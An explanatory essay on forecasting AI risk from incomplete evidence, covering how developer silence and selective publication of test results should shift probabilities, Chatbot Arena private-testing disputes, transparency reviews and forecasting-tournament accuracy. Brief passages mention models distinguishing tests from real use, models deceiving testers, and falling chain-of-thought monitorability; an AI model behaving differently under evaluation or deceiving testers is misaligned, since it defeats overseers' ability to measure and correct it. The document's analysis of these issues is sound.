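The same silence raises the forecaster's probability from 30% to 51% when it comes from the developer that plays down danger, and lowers it from 30% to 12.5% when it comes from the one that advertises strength.

The general formula uses t for the chance that a test took place, a for the share of alarming results that the developer publishes, and r for the share of reassuring ones:

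likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − t × a) / (1 − t × r)

The top line is the chance of silence if the model is dangerous, and the bottom line is the chance of silence if it is harmless. The ratio is 0.68 / 0.28, or about 2.4, for the developer that plays down danger, and 0.28 / 0.84, or one third, for the one that advertises strength. Silence raises the probability of danger when a is smaller than r and lowers it when a is larger.

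The chance of a test affects only how far the probability moves:

| Chance that a test took place | Plays down danger | Advertises strength |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 27% |
| 50% | 38% | 21% |
| 80% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 72% | 5% |

A forecaster who knows nothing about the developer's habits can use the formula to set limits on the probability. If there is an 80% chance that the developer ran a test, the most secretive developer would publish every reassuring result and no alarming ones, and its silence would raise the probability to 68%. The most boastful would do the opposite, and its silence would lower the probability to 8%. Every assumption about publishing habits gives a probability within that range. An unreliable test would narrow the range, because its results would be less informative.

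The right values of a and r depend on the capability as well as the developer. If curl's lead developer was right that the hype about Anthropic's Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, silence about a later model's hacking ability should be mildly reassuring, because the company would probably have advertised it. The same company might be much less eager to publish evidence that a model had deceived its testers, since that wouldn't help sales. The cryptography findings of late 2026 don't quite fit either pattern, because the companies announced them but withheld the details.

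What silence implies also depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose a developer eventually publishes 90% of its reassuring results and 90% of its alarming ones, but takes a month to publish the reassuring ones and up to a year to publish the alarming ones, which have to wait for a fix. After a month it has published 90% of the reassuring results and, say, 30% of the alarming ones. Silence at that point raises the probability from 30% to 54%. After a year the two rates are equal, and continued silence returns the probability to 30%. The forecaster should therefore be most worried early on and less worried later, although most people would expect the opposite.

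### When the developer's motive is uncertain

Forecasters usually can't tell which kind of developer they are dealing with. Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer is equally likely to play down danger or advertise strength. The developer's silence should then lower the forecaster's estimate from its starting figure of 30%. The obvious approach, averaging 51% and 12.5%, wrongly raises it to about 32%.

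The mistake is to forget that silence is also evidence about the developer. In the example, the developer that advertises strength is silent about 672 models in 1,000, and the one that plays down danger is silent about 400, so a silent developer is more likely to be the kind that advertises strength. Adding the two groups together accounts for this. Of the 400 + 672 = 1,072 models with nothing published, 204 + 84 = 288 are dangerous, so the probability that such a model is dangerous is about 27%.

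In symbols, with m standing for each possible motive:

P(silence | H) = sum over m of P(m) × P(silence | H, m)

The forecaster does the same for not-H and divides one total by the other. The forecaster therefore averages the chances of silence before applying Bayes' rule. With these numbers, silence raises the probability of danger only if the forecaster was already more than 58% sure that the developer plays down danger.

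A developer's silence can be nearly worthless as evidence even when the developer has run the test and knows the answer. It might only move a forecaster's estimate from 30% to 27%. The forecaster may learn more by investigating the developer's motives, for example by looking at how it handled earlier results that later leaked, than by waiting another month for an announcement.

### Data missing not at random

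Statisticians face the same problem with incomplete surveys, and Donald Rubin set out the standard theory in 1976. If a computer fault erases answers at random from an income survey, the remaining answers are still a fair sample. If older people skip the income question more often, but richer and poorer people of the same age skip it equally often, an analyst who knows everyone's age can correct for the gaps. But if people skip the question because they are rich, the gaps depend on the missing incomes, and statisticians call the data "missing not at random." Unpublished AI results are usually of this kind, because the decision to publish depends partly on the result.

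An outsider can't tell from the published results alone how misleading they are. The developer that plays down danger published 96 alarming results and 504 reassuring ones, so 16% of its published results were alarming although 30% of its models were dangerous. An honest developer could publish the same numbers. Suppose 16% of its 1,000 models are dangerous, and it tests 80% of its models and publishes 75% of its results regardless of what they show. It would test 128 dangerous models and 672 harmless ones, and publish 96 alarming results and 504 reassuring ones.

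To tell these developers apart, the forecaster needs information from outside the published record, such as an independent test of the models that a developer said nothing about. More published results of the same kind would not help. Without such outside information, the best option is a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with several plausible publication rates and reporting the range of answers.

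When a developer does publish results, a forecaster must likewise consider how the developer selected them as well as what they show. Suppose a dangerous model passes any one safety test half the time and a harmless model passes 90% of the time. If the developer ran a single test and published a pass, the likelihood ratio for danger is 0.5 / 0.9, which lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 19%. The rate at which the developer publishes passes cancels out here because it is the same for dangerous and harmless models.

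A published pass is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer ran five tests and published only that one. A dangerous model would have a 97% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, and a harmless model would be almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 30% to 29%. A reader of the report would see the same single pass if the developer had run only one test, so it helps to know before a test starts that it will take place and how many others the developer plans to run.

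### Whether people make the correction

Unravelling depends on outsiders reasoning well about silence, and laboratory experiments suggest that many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete.

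How much the senders withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a developer that keeps quiet about bad results may be responding sensibly to a public that fails to notice.

Receivers in that game had to guess another person's strategy. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that difficulty by telling participants exactly how a computer would select the evidence. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as that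 guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to reach three. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

In one round, people who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Since they had guessed "above 100", the two missing numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70. The correct estimate was therefore:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

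The median estimate was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median estimate was 110. Both groups had the same information, but only the control group saw all of it on the screen.

Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Across eight rounds, the 74 people with missing numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. The mistake cut their expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

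Very few people consistently made the partial correction that this average suggests. In this and two similar versions of the experiment, Enke found that 60% of people had a most common rule at one of the extremes, either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them. So if a group's average forecast moves only a bit in response to silence, some of its members may have done the calculation while others never thought of it.

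Almost 80% of participants could correctly work out the average of numbers known to be above or below 100 when Enke asked them directly, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. In another version, the computer chose which numbers to show at random, so there was no bias to correct, and people still ignored the ones they couldn't see. They also ignored the missing numbers more often when the visible ones were awkward to add up, even though every missing number was a 70. A long technical report full of benchmark scores may likewise occupy readers with the published results and make them more likely to overlook what was left out.

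Enke added one line to the instructions and the screen, telling people to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show. The hint reduced the median error from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. The smaller fall in the average suggests that some people noticed the missing numbers but still didn't know what to do about them.

The basic finding has held up in repeated tests. Enke got similar results in a rerun of the main version with 75 new participants and in an earlier set of experiments that used 15 numbers instead of six. In the earlier set, people could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other participants, but they mostly kept their original answers. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of other people's investments. The error was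 worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, perhaps because skilled investors avoid bad projects, which makes the visible outcomes look better than the average project.

The evidence on feedback is less consistent. Jin and colleagues found that people weren't suspicious enough of silence when they got no feedback, which suggests that feedback may fix this. But Enke gave some participants the correct answer after each of three practice rounds, and their later estimates were no better. Three rounds may have been too few, or it may be easier to learn to distrust a person than to correct for a computer's rule. AI forecasters are worse off, because they may never find out what an unpublished test showed.

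These results may not apply to professional forecasters. Most of Enke's participants had less than a minute per estimate and little money at stake, and people with better school grades made smaller errors. But the participants also knew the selection rule exactly, which nobody outside an AI company does. The experiments measured only one kind of mistake. A forecaster who treats every silence as a cover-up would do well with a developer that plays down danger but badly with one that advertises strength.

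Forecasters can easily apply Enke's hint. Before opening a developer's safety report, they can list the tests the developer probably ran, then check which ones the report leaves out.

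## How far does selective release distort the public record?

Selective release means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. Developers can leave a bad test out of a safety report, publish only the best of many attempts, time an announcement for effect, or keep a frightening result private. Some of these practices make AI look more capable than it is and others make it look less capable, so a forecaster who discounts all published results by the same amount will often correct in the wrong direction.

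| Practice | Usual effect on the public picture | How well researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many private attempts | AI looks too capable | Well, on one public ranking |
| Leaving out unfavourable tests | AI looks too capable or too safe | Partly, because reviewers can count gaps but not see what belongs in them |
| Timing a release for effect | AI looks too capable for a while | Hardly at all |
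| Withholding alarming details for safety | AI looks less capable than it is | Hardly at all |
| Publicising alarming results for attention | AI looks too capable and too dangerous | In single cases |
| Publishing successes without the failed attempts | AI looks too reliable | Well in psychology, less well in AI |

### The best of ten equal systems

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. The test is noisy, so the measured scores vary around 1,200 with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will average about 1,215, which is about 15 points too high.

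If the noise is normally distributed, a single score has a 93.3% chance of falling below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The chance that all ten scores fall below that point is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 50%, so the best of ten is as likely to land above it as below it. The best score's average is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, because a very lucky score can be far above the rest.

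| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Going from one tested version to ten adds twice as much distortion as going from ten to fifty. A forecaster who knows only that a developer tested "dozens" of versions can therefore correct for it fairly well, but the correction is much less accurate if the forecaster can't tell whether the developer tested one version or ten.

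Real versions differ in quality, so the winner usually deserves some of its lead. Call the standard deviation of the noise σ, that of the true scores τ, and the figure from the table k. If both follow bell curves, the winner's score exceeds its own true level by an average of:

luck = k × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If σ and τ are both 10 points, the best of ten versions will score about 22 points above the family average, and 11 of those points will be luck.

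### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

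Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena's ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million contests. They found that developers could enter several unreleased versions under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the one they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

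The paper first estimates the benefit by simulation, but its two figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20, are inconsistent. Testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so neither figure is a safe basis for a correction.

Their experiment on the live ranking is more useful. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models scored between those results. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team disclosed that several members worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

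Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its ranking, because the gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to assume. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed.

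Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between versions. It argued that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the gain from luck is a bias. For M equally good versions with n votes each, that gain is roughly proportional to √(log M / n), so it is small when n is large.

Arena was right about the simulation, but its own figure of an 11-point gain from 50 tests may be too low for models with fewer votes. That figure implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. In the experiment with identical models, the margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those were 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11, and the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 22 points by chance. Luck therefore probably adds 10 or 20 points rather than 100. That is a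 tiny difference in quality, but it can easily change which model ranks first, since four models are within 17 points of each other.

If the old votes stay in the score, new votes also shrink a lucky gain more slowly than Arena implied. A gain of 11 points from 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points after another 2,000 votes, and to about 1 point after another 27,000.

A bigger problem with treating real differences as harmless is that the tested model may not be the one released. Meta, for example, entered a different Llama 4 model in Arena from the one it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes may have been accurate, but they were for a model that the public could not download. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief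 AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change, and developers can still test several versions and withdraw them. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, so readers know that the score may partly reflect luck, but not how many other versions scored lower.

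### Omissions, timing and failed attempts

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, which rivals to compare themselves with and often how to run the rivals' tests, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. Ignoring benchmarks that only one company reports partly corrects for this. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) did so with five developers' release reports, keeping only benchmarks that appeared in at least two. This method still misses any benchmark that every company has dropped.

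The best evidence of omission concerns social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 release reports from developers on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A report received 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77, while outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

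That comparison is unfair to developers, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. An outsider with nothing to report on privacy would never have entered the sample. Changes in companies' reporting over time are better evidence of selective release. Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and the industry's reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One developer said in an interview that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Others blamed a lack of good tests, so some of the gaps probably have innocent causes.

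Distortion from the timing of releases is harder to measure. When OpenAI announced o3 at the end of 2024, it advertised the model's result on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark to be created and agreed with its makers to keep the partnership secret until the release. OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. This doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but people who had followed the benchmark before then didn't know they had a reason to question OpenAI's results on it.

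Companies may also hold back a finished model until a rival makes news. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day. Singh and colleagues treat these quick changes as a sign that companies were testing many versions in parallel. The changes could also have happened because a company had a model ready and waited for the right day to release it. This distortion is usually short-lived, so forecasters can avoid most of it by making only small changes to their forecasts in the week of a launch.

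Alarming results can distort the public record in either direction, depending on whether they are publicised or withheld. Publicity about the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found probably overstated their severity, judging by the maintainers' lower ratings. Secrecy makes risks look smaller than they are, but outsiders can't measure the effect of a result that stays completely hidden. The delays they can see give only a minimum estimate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, reached the public in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension within days. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before its public launch on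 9 July.

Researchers outside the companies also release results selectively, publishing a success without the failures that came before it. The clearest measurement comes from psychology, where a large project repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

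AI experiments may be more vulnerable to selective release because another attempt costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran the experiment in 2,430 ways, changing details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on these choices, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect. A researcher could have published any of these findings, and even shown that it held across three models.

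How much failed runs matter depends on the claim. Suppose a model finds a serious software flaw once in every 1,000 runs. Someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 1% for ten runs. The failed runs hardly weaken the claim that an attacker could find such a flaw, provided the attacker can afford the runs and recognise a success. They only indicate the cost of finding it. But they refute the claim that the model is a reliable security researcher. Anthropic reported the number of runs and the cost for its OpenBSD search, so readers could judge both claims.

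### What the reviews of reporting found

Several groups have tried to measure how complete the public record is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored what companies disclose about building, testing and selling their main models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, graded companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce such risks, asked experts to grade companies' overall safety practices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked published test results for the details readers need to interpret them.

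| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 companies' plans, 65 weighted criteria | Scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, seven reviewers | Overall grades from F to C+ |
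| *Evaluation Cards* | About 102,000 results for 5,816 models | 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test |

The fall in the transparency index is real, but its size is hard to judge. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which tied for the lowest score at 14. A new rule had also raised the 2024 average by letting companies disclose new information in their reports to the index. Six companies that took part in both years lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). The index also partly measures effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models covered, so the index is already old.

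Its most useful finding for a forecaster is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being very capable, and outsiders have no way to correct the scores for this.

SaferAI's scores are very low partly because it borrowed its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. The reviewers scored whether companies had made written commitments, not how good those commitments were or what the companies do in practice. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a change log, so a forecaster should check that a commitment is still in the current version of the company's document.

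The Future of Life Institute's grades need even more care. Its reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The "information sharing" grade also counts whether a company took part in that survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which helps a forecaster much in estimating hidden test results.

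*Evaluation Cards* comes closest to checking whether published scores are right. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of its model-benchmark pairs. In 51.9% of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Different test settings could explain many of these differences, but the details needed to check are usually missing. The project drew on public databases, so it may have missed details that companies published elsewhere.

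All four reviews measure how much is missing, but the distortion from selective release depends on which results are missing. Suppose one developer publishes half of its reassuring results and half of its alarming ones, while another publishes 90% of the reassuring ones and 60% of the alarming ones. The second developer would score higher on any transparency index. But if 30% of each developer's results are alarming, alarming results will make up 30% of what the first publishes and only 22% of what the second publishes. A low score is a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on whether they announce changes to released models, warns against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct.

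Developers do sometimes publish bad news. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reviewed what three companies disclose about whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. None of the companies reported all five measures the paper recommends, but OpenAI disclosed a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

### Does the public record overstate or understate AI?

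Some people think public evidence overstates what AI can do, because companies are advertising, while others think it understates AI's abilities, because the strongest models and the worst findings stay private. Both can be true of the same score, because a company can exaggerate how good its public model is while keeping a better one unreleased.

A rough formula puts the two together:

net overstatement = selection gain − (monthly progress × months of delay)

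As an invented example, suppose choosing the best version inflates a score by 15 points, and the leading models improve by 10 points a month. If the best private model is six weeks ahead of the public one, the two errors cancel, and the public score is accurate for the private model. If it is six months ahead, the public score understates the private model by 45 points, even though it still overstates the public model by 15.

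The right correction depends on what is being forecast. Advertising is the main worry when comparing two similar public models or judging how reliably a model does commercially valuable work. In these cases, the forecaster should subtract the gain due to selection from the reported scores, look for results from people who don't sell the model, and treat small leads as ties. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

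Secrecy matters more when the question is whether any AI system can already do something dangerous. For this question, forecasters should treat public evidence as showing what systems could do at an earlier date, and allow for progress since then. For hacking ability, two months is a reasonable minimum lag, based on the gap between Mythos and Fable 5, but it excludes the time Anthropic had Mythos before announcing it. The understatement grows as progress speeds up, whereas the error from lucky scores can be reduced with bigger tests. Progress is fast in 2026, so understatement is probably the more serious risk for forecasts of what the best systems can do.

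Even developers may underestimate their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Publishing every private test result would therefore not fully correct the public record.

Developers usually have reason to keep safety failures private, whether they want to attract customers or prevent misuse. A developer's public safety record is therefore likely to look better than its private one, unless it gains from frightening people.

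### Practices that shrink the bias

The simplest improvement is for developers to publish the number of attempts. If a developer reported "best of 27 versions" with the margin of error, any reader could correct for luck. This would reveal no trade secrets about how the model works and nothing useful to an attacker.

Preregistration goes further by having researchers publicly commit to their question, method and analysis before collecting any data. If the result never appears, outsiders can see that it is missing. Medicine has the longest experience of this, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, launched in 2000, now has more than half a million entries. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in the social sciences report smaller effects and more often find no effect. Less selective publishing would produce this pattern, although careful researchers may also be more likely to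 preregister.

Researchers who use her template for AI experiments are asked to report the exact model version, the full instructions given to it, and the rules for discarding answers. They are also asked how many versions of the instructions they tried beforehand and which other models they tested. Without that history, a developer could run a test privately, pass it, and then register it. But the template relies on researchers to report the history honestly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests the stricter rule of registering the test for a model that doesn't exist yet. Outside researchers can't tune an experiment to a model they have never used, though a developer with early access still could.

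Null results also need an outlet. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a preregistered study with its unreliable measurements acknowledged in the title, is a rare example from AI. A public register of dangerous-capability tests could list each test's date, its general subject and whether the developer completed it, without disclosing the results.

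## How accurate are forecasts made without the confidential evidence?

Forecasters who correct for delay, silence and selective release still lack the confidential evidence itself. Geopolitics offers the best measure of how much accuracy they lose as a result, because the US government ran forecasting contests both inside and outside its classified network in the early 2010s. The contests showed something narrower than the claim people often use them to support, that secret information barely helps. Forecasts about AI also depend more than geopolitical forecasts do on facts that somebody already knows.

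### The 30% claim

David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post on 1 November 2013 that the top forecasters in a government forecasting project had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts and other secret data. These forecasters came from universities and elsewhere.

The project was a tournament in which IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded several teams to find the best way of combining many people's probability estimates. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited thousands of members of the public and named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

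A separate prediction market on the intelligence staff's classified network collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

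Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market. The error measure was a version of the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and what happened, so lower is better. The best method scored about 0.15 and the classified market about 0.23. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of someone who says 93% every time and is right 93% of the time, which scores about 0.13 on the project's scale. By the same arithmetic, 0.15 is like saying 92% every time and being right 92% of the time, and 0.23 is like doing the same at 87%.

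This can't be the full source of Ignatius's figure, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what he saw, and they admit that imprecise wording on their company's website added to the confusion. The comparison also had no group made up only of superforecasters. The winning method combined forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%.

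Much of its advantage probably came from that processing. A review of the evidence by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, lists how other ways of combining the public forecasts did:

| How the project combined its forecasts | Result against the classified market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About level |
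| Best weighted method | 34.7% more accurate |

Goldstein's team picked the best method after seeing the scores, although several others came within 2% of it. The project also rewarded its forecasters using the same error measure as the comparison, while the classified market rewarded its traders under a different rule. This difference may have helped the outsiders a little.

The fairest test compares the analysts' classified market with the market that had no access to secrets, and the two were about equally accurate. So access to secrets gave the analysts no clear advantage on these questions. The secrets could still have been useful if other things held the analysts back. Few people can join a classified market, which makes its prices less reliable. In the discussion below the review, a commenter who co-wrote *Keeping Score*, a 2021 white paper on government forecasting, pointed out that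 analysts are specialists and may have been betting on subjects outside their own. The white paper cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. That habit could make an analyst's forecasts less accurate with secret information than without it.

The choice of questions probably helped the outsiders too. Judges must be able to check the outcomes, usually in the news, so tournaments leave out most questions whose answers stay secret, where intercepted communications would help most.

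### Secret reports and the secret market

Another study of the same classified market, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), is often cited in this argument, although all its participants had classified access. Stastny and Lehner posted 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the truth, and those implied by the reports were 42 points away.

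Their result concerns how people combine secret information, and it can't show how much the information is worth. It is also less secure than it looks. In 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found that readers' interpretations tended to follow their own opinions. He also compared the market with the readers' personal forecasts, which gave a surprising result:

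| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Forecast that readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

The reports' implied forecasts were no better than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25 on this scale. Analysts working alone did about as well as the market, and their average score improved after they read the reports.

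That improvement is the closest these studies come to measuring what a confidential document adds. The error fell by almost a quarter, but the evidence for the improvement is weak. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that became more accurate and 91 that became less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mandel's reported spread for the updated scores is also close to the largest mathematically possible for that average, so the table may contain an error.

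In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's own forecast after reading it, and in 32 of those the new estimate was more accurate. The reports' facts and reasoning apparently helped readers even when the conclusions were wrong. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that a forecaster who receives only the conclusion of a confidential report may be missing its most useful part.

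People with classified access also overestimated how likely events were. Events that the reports implied were around 70% likely happened 33% of the time, and events given a similar probability by the market happened 27% of the time. An insider's warning about AI could therefore be sincere and well informed but still overstate the risk.

Mandel wanted a cleaner trial, in which analysts would answer the same questions by different methods. Nobody can run that trial on the market now, because the market's funding ended in 2020. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market. More than half of the 25 interviewees thought this was partly because decision-makers lacked interest in numerical probabilities.

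### Forecasts of biological risk from AI

The closest evidence for AI comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Participants in both studies made predictions before they saw an important result.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists gave similar answers.

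Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the forecasts and at least five years earlier than most had predicted.

The two risk figures also show how unlikely the experts must have thought this was. If c is the chance that AI meets the condition in time, and b is the risk if it doesn't, then a consistent forecaster's overall risk is:

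0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × b

Since b can't be negative, c is at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. This bound is approximate, because the medians may come from different people. But anyone who held these views should have raised their estimate of the overall risk fivefold when they learned about o3.

Secrecy explains at most part of this error. OpenAI may have known more about o3 than the public did, but nobody could know how the model compared with teams of virologists until someone gave both the same test. Evidence about AI is sometimes missing because nobody has run the experiment, rather than because it is confidential. The same experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material could bring the risk back down to 0.4%, so the capability result alone doesn't show how high the risk now is.

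The institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three main tasks.

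| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But the forecasters knew which models the trial used and still expected far too much of them.

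Three months later, 65 of the study's participants gave new estimates after learning the trial's result, which had been confidential. Twenty-six lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together, but participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result.

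It is odd that the starting figure was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, when o3 had since met the condition that experts had linked to 1.5%. Different people took part, and Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure higher if anything. The news about o3 seems to have changed forecasts much less than the experts had said it would. If so, releasing a confidential result may change policymakers' probabilities less than its holders fear or hope.

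Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much practical help it would give beginners. Raising every estimate to allow for hidden capabilities would have fixed the first error but made the second worse.

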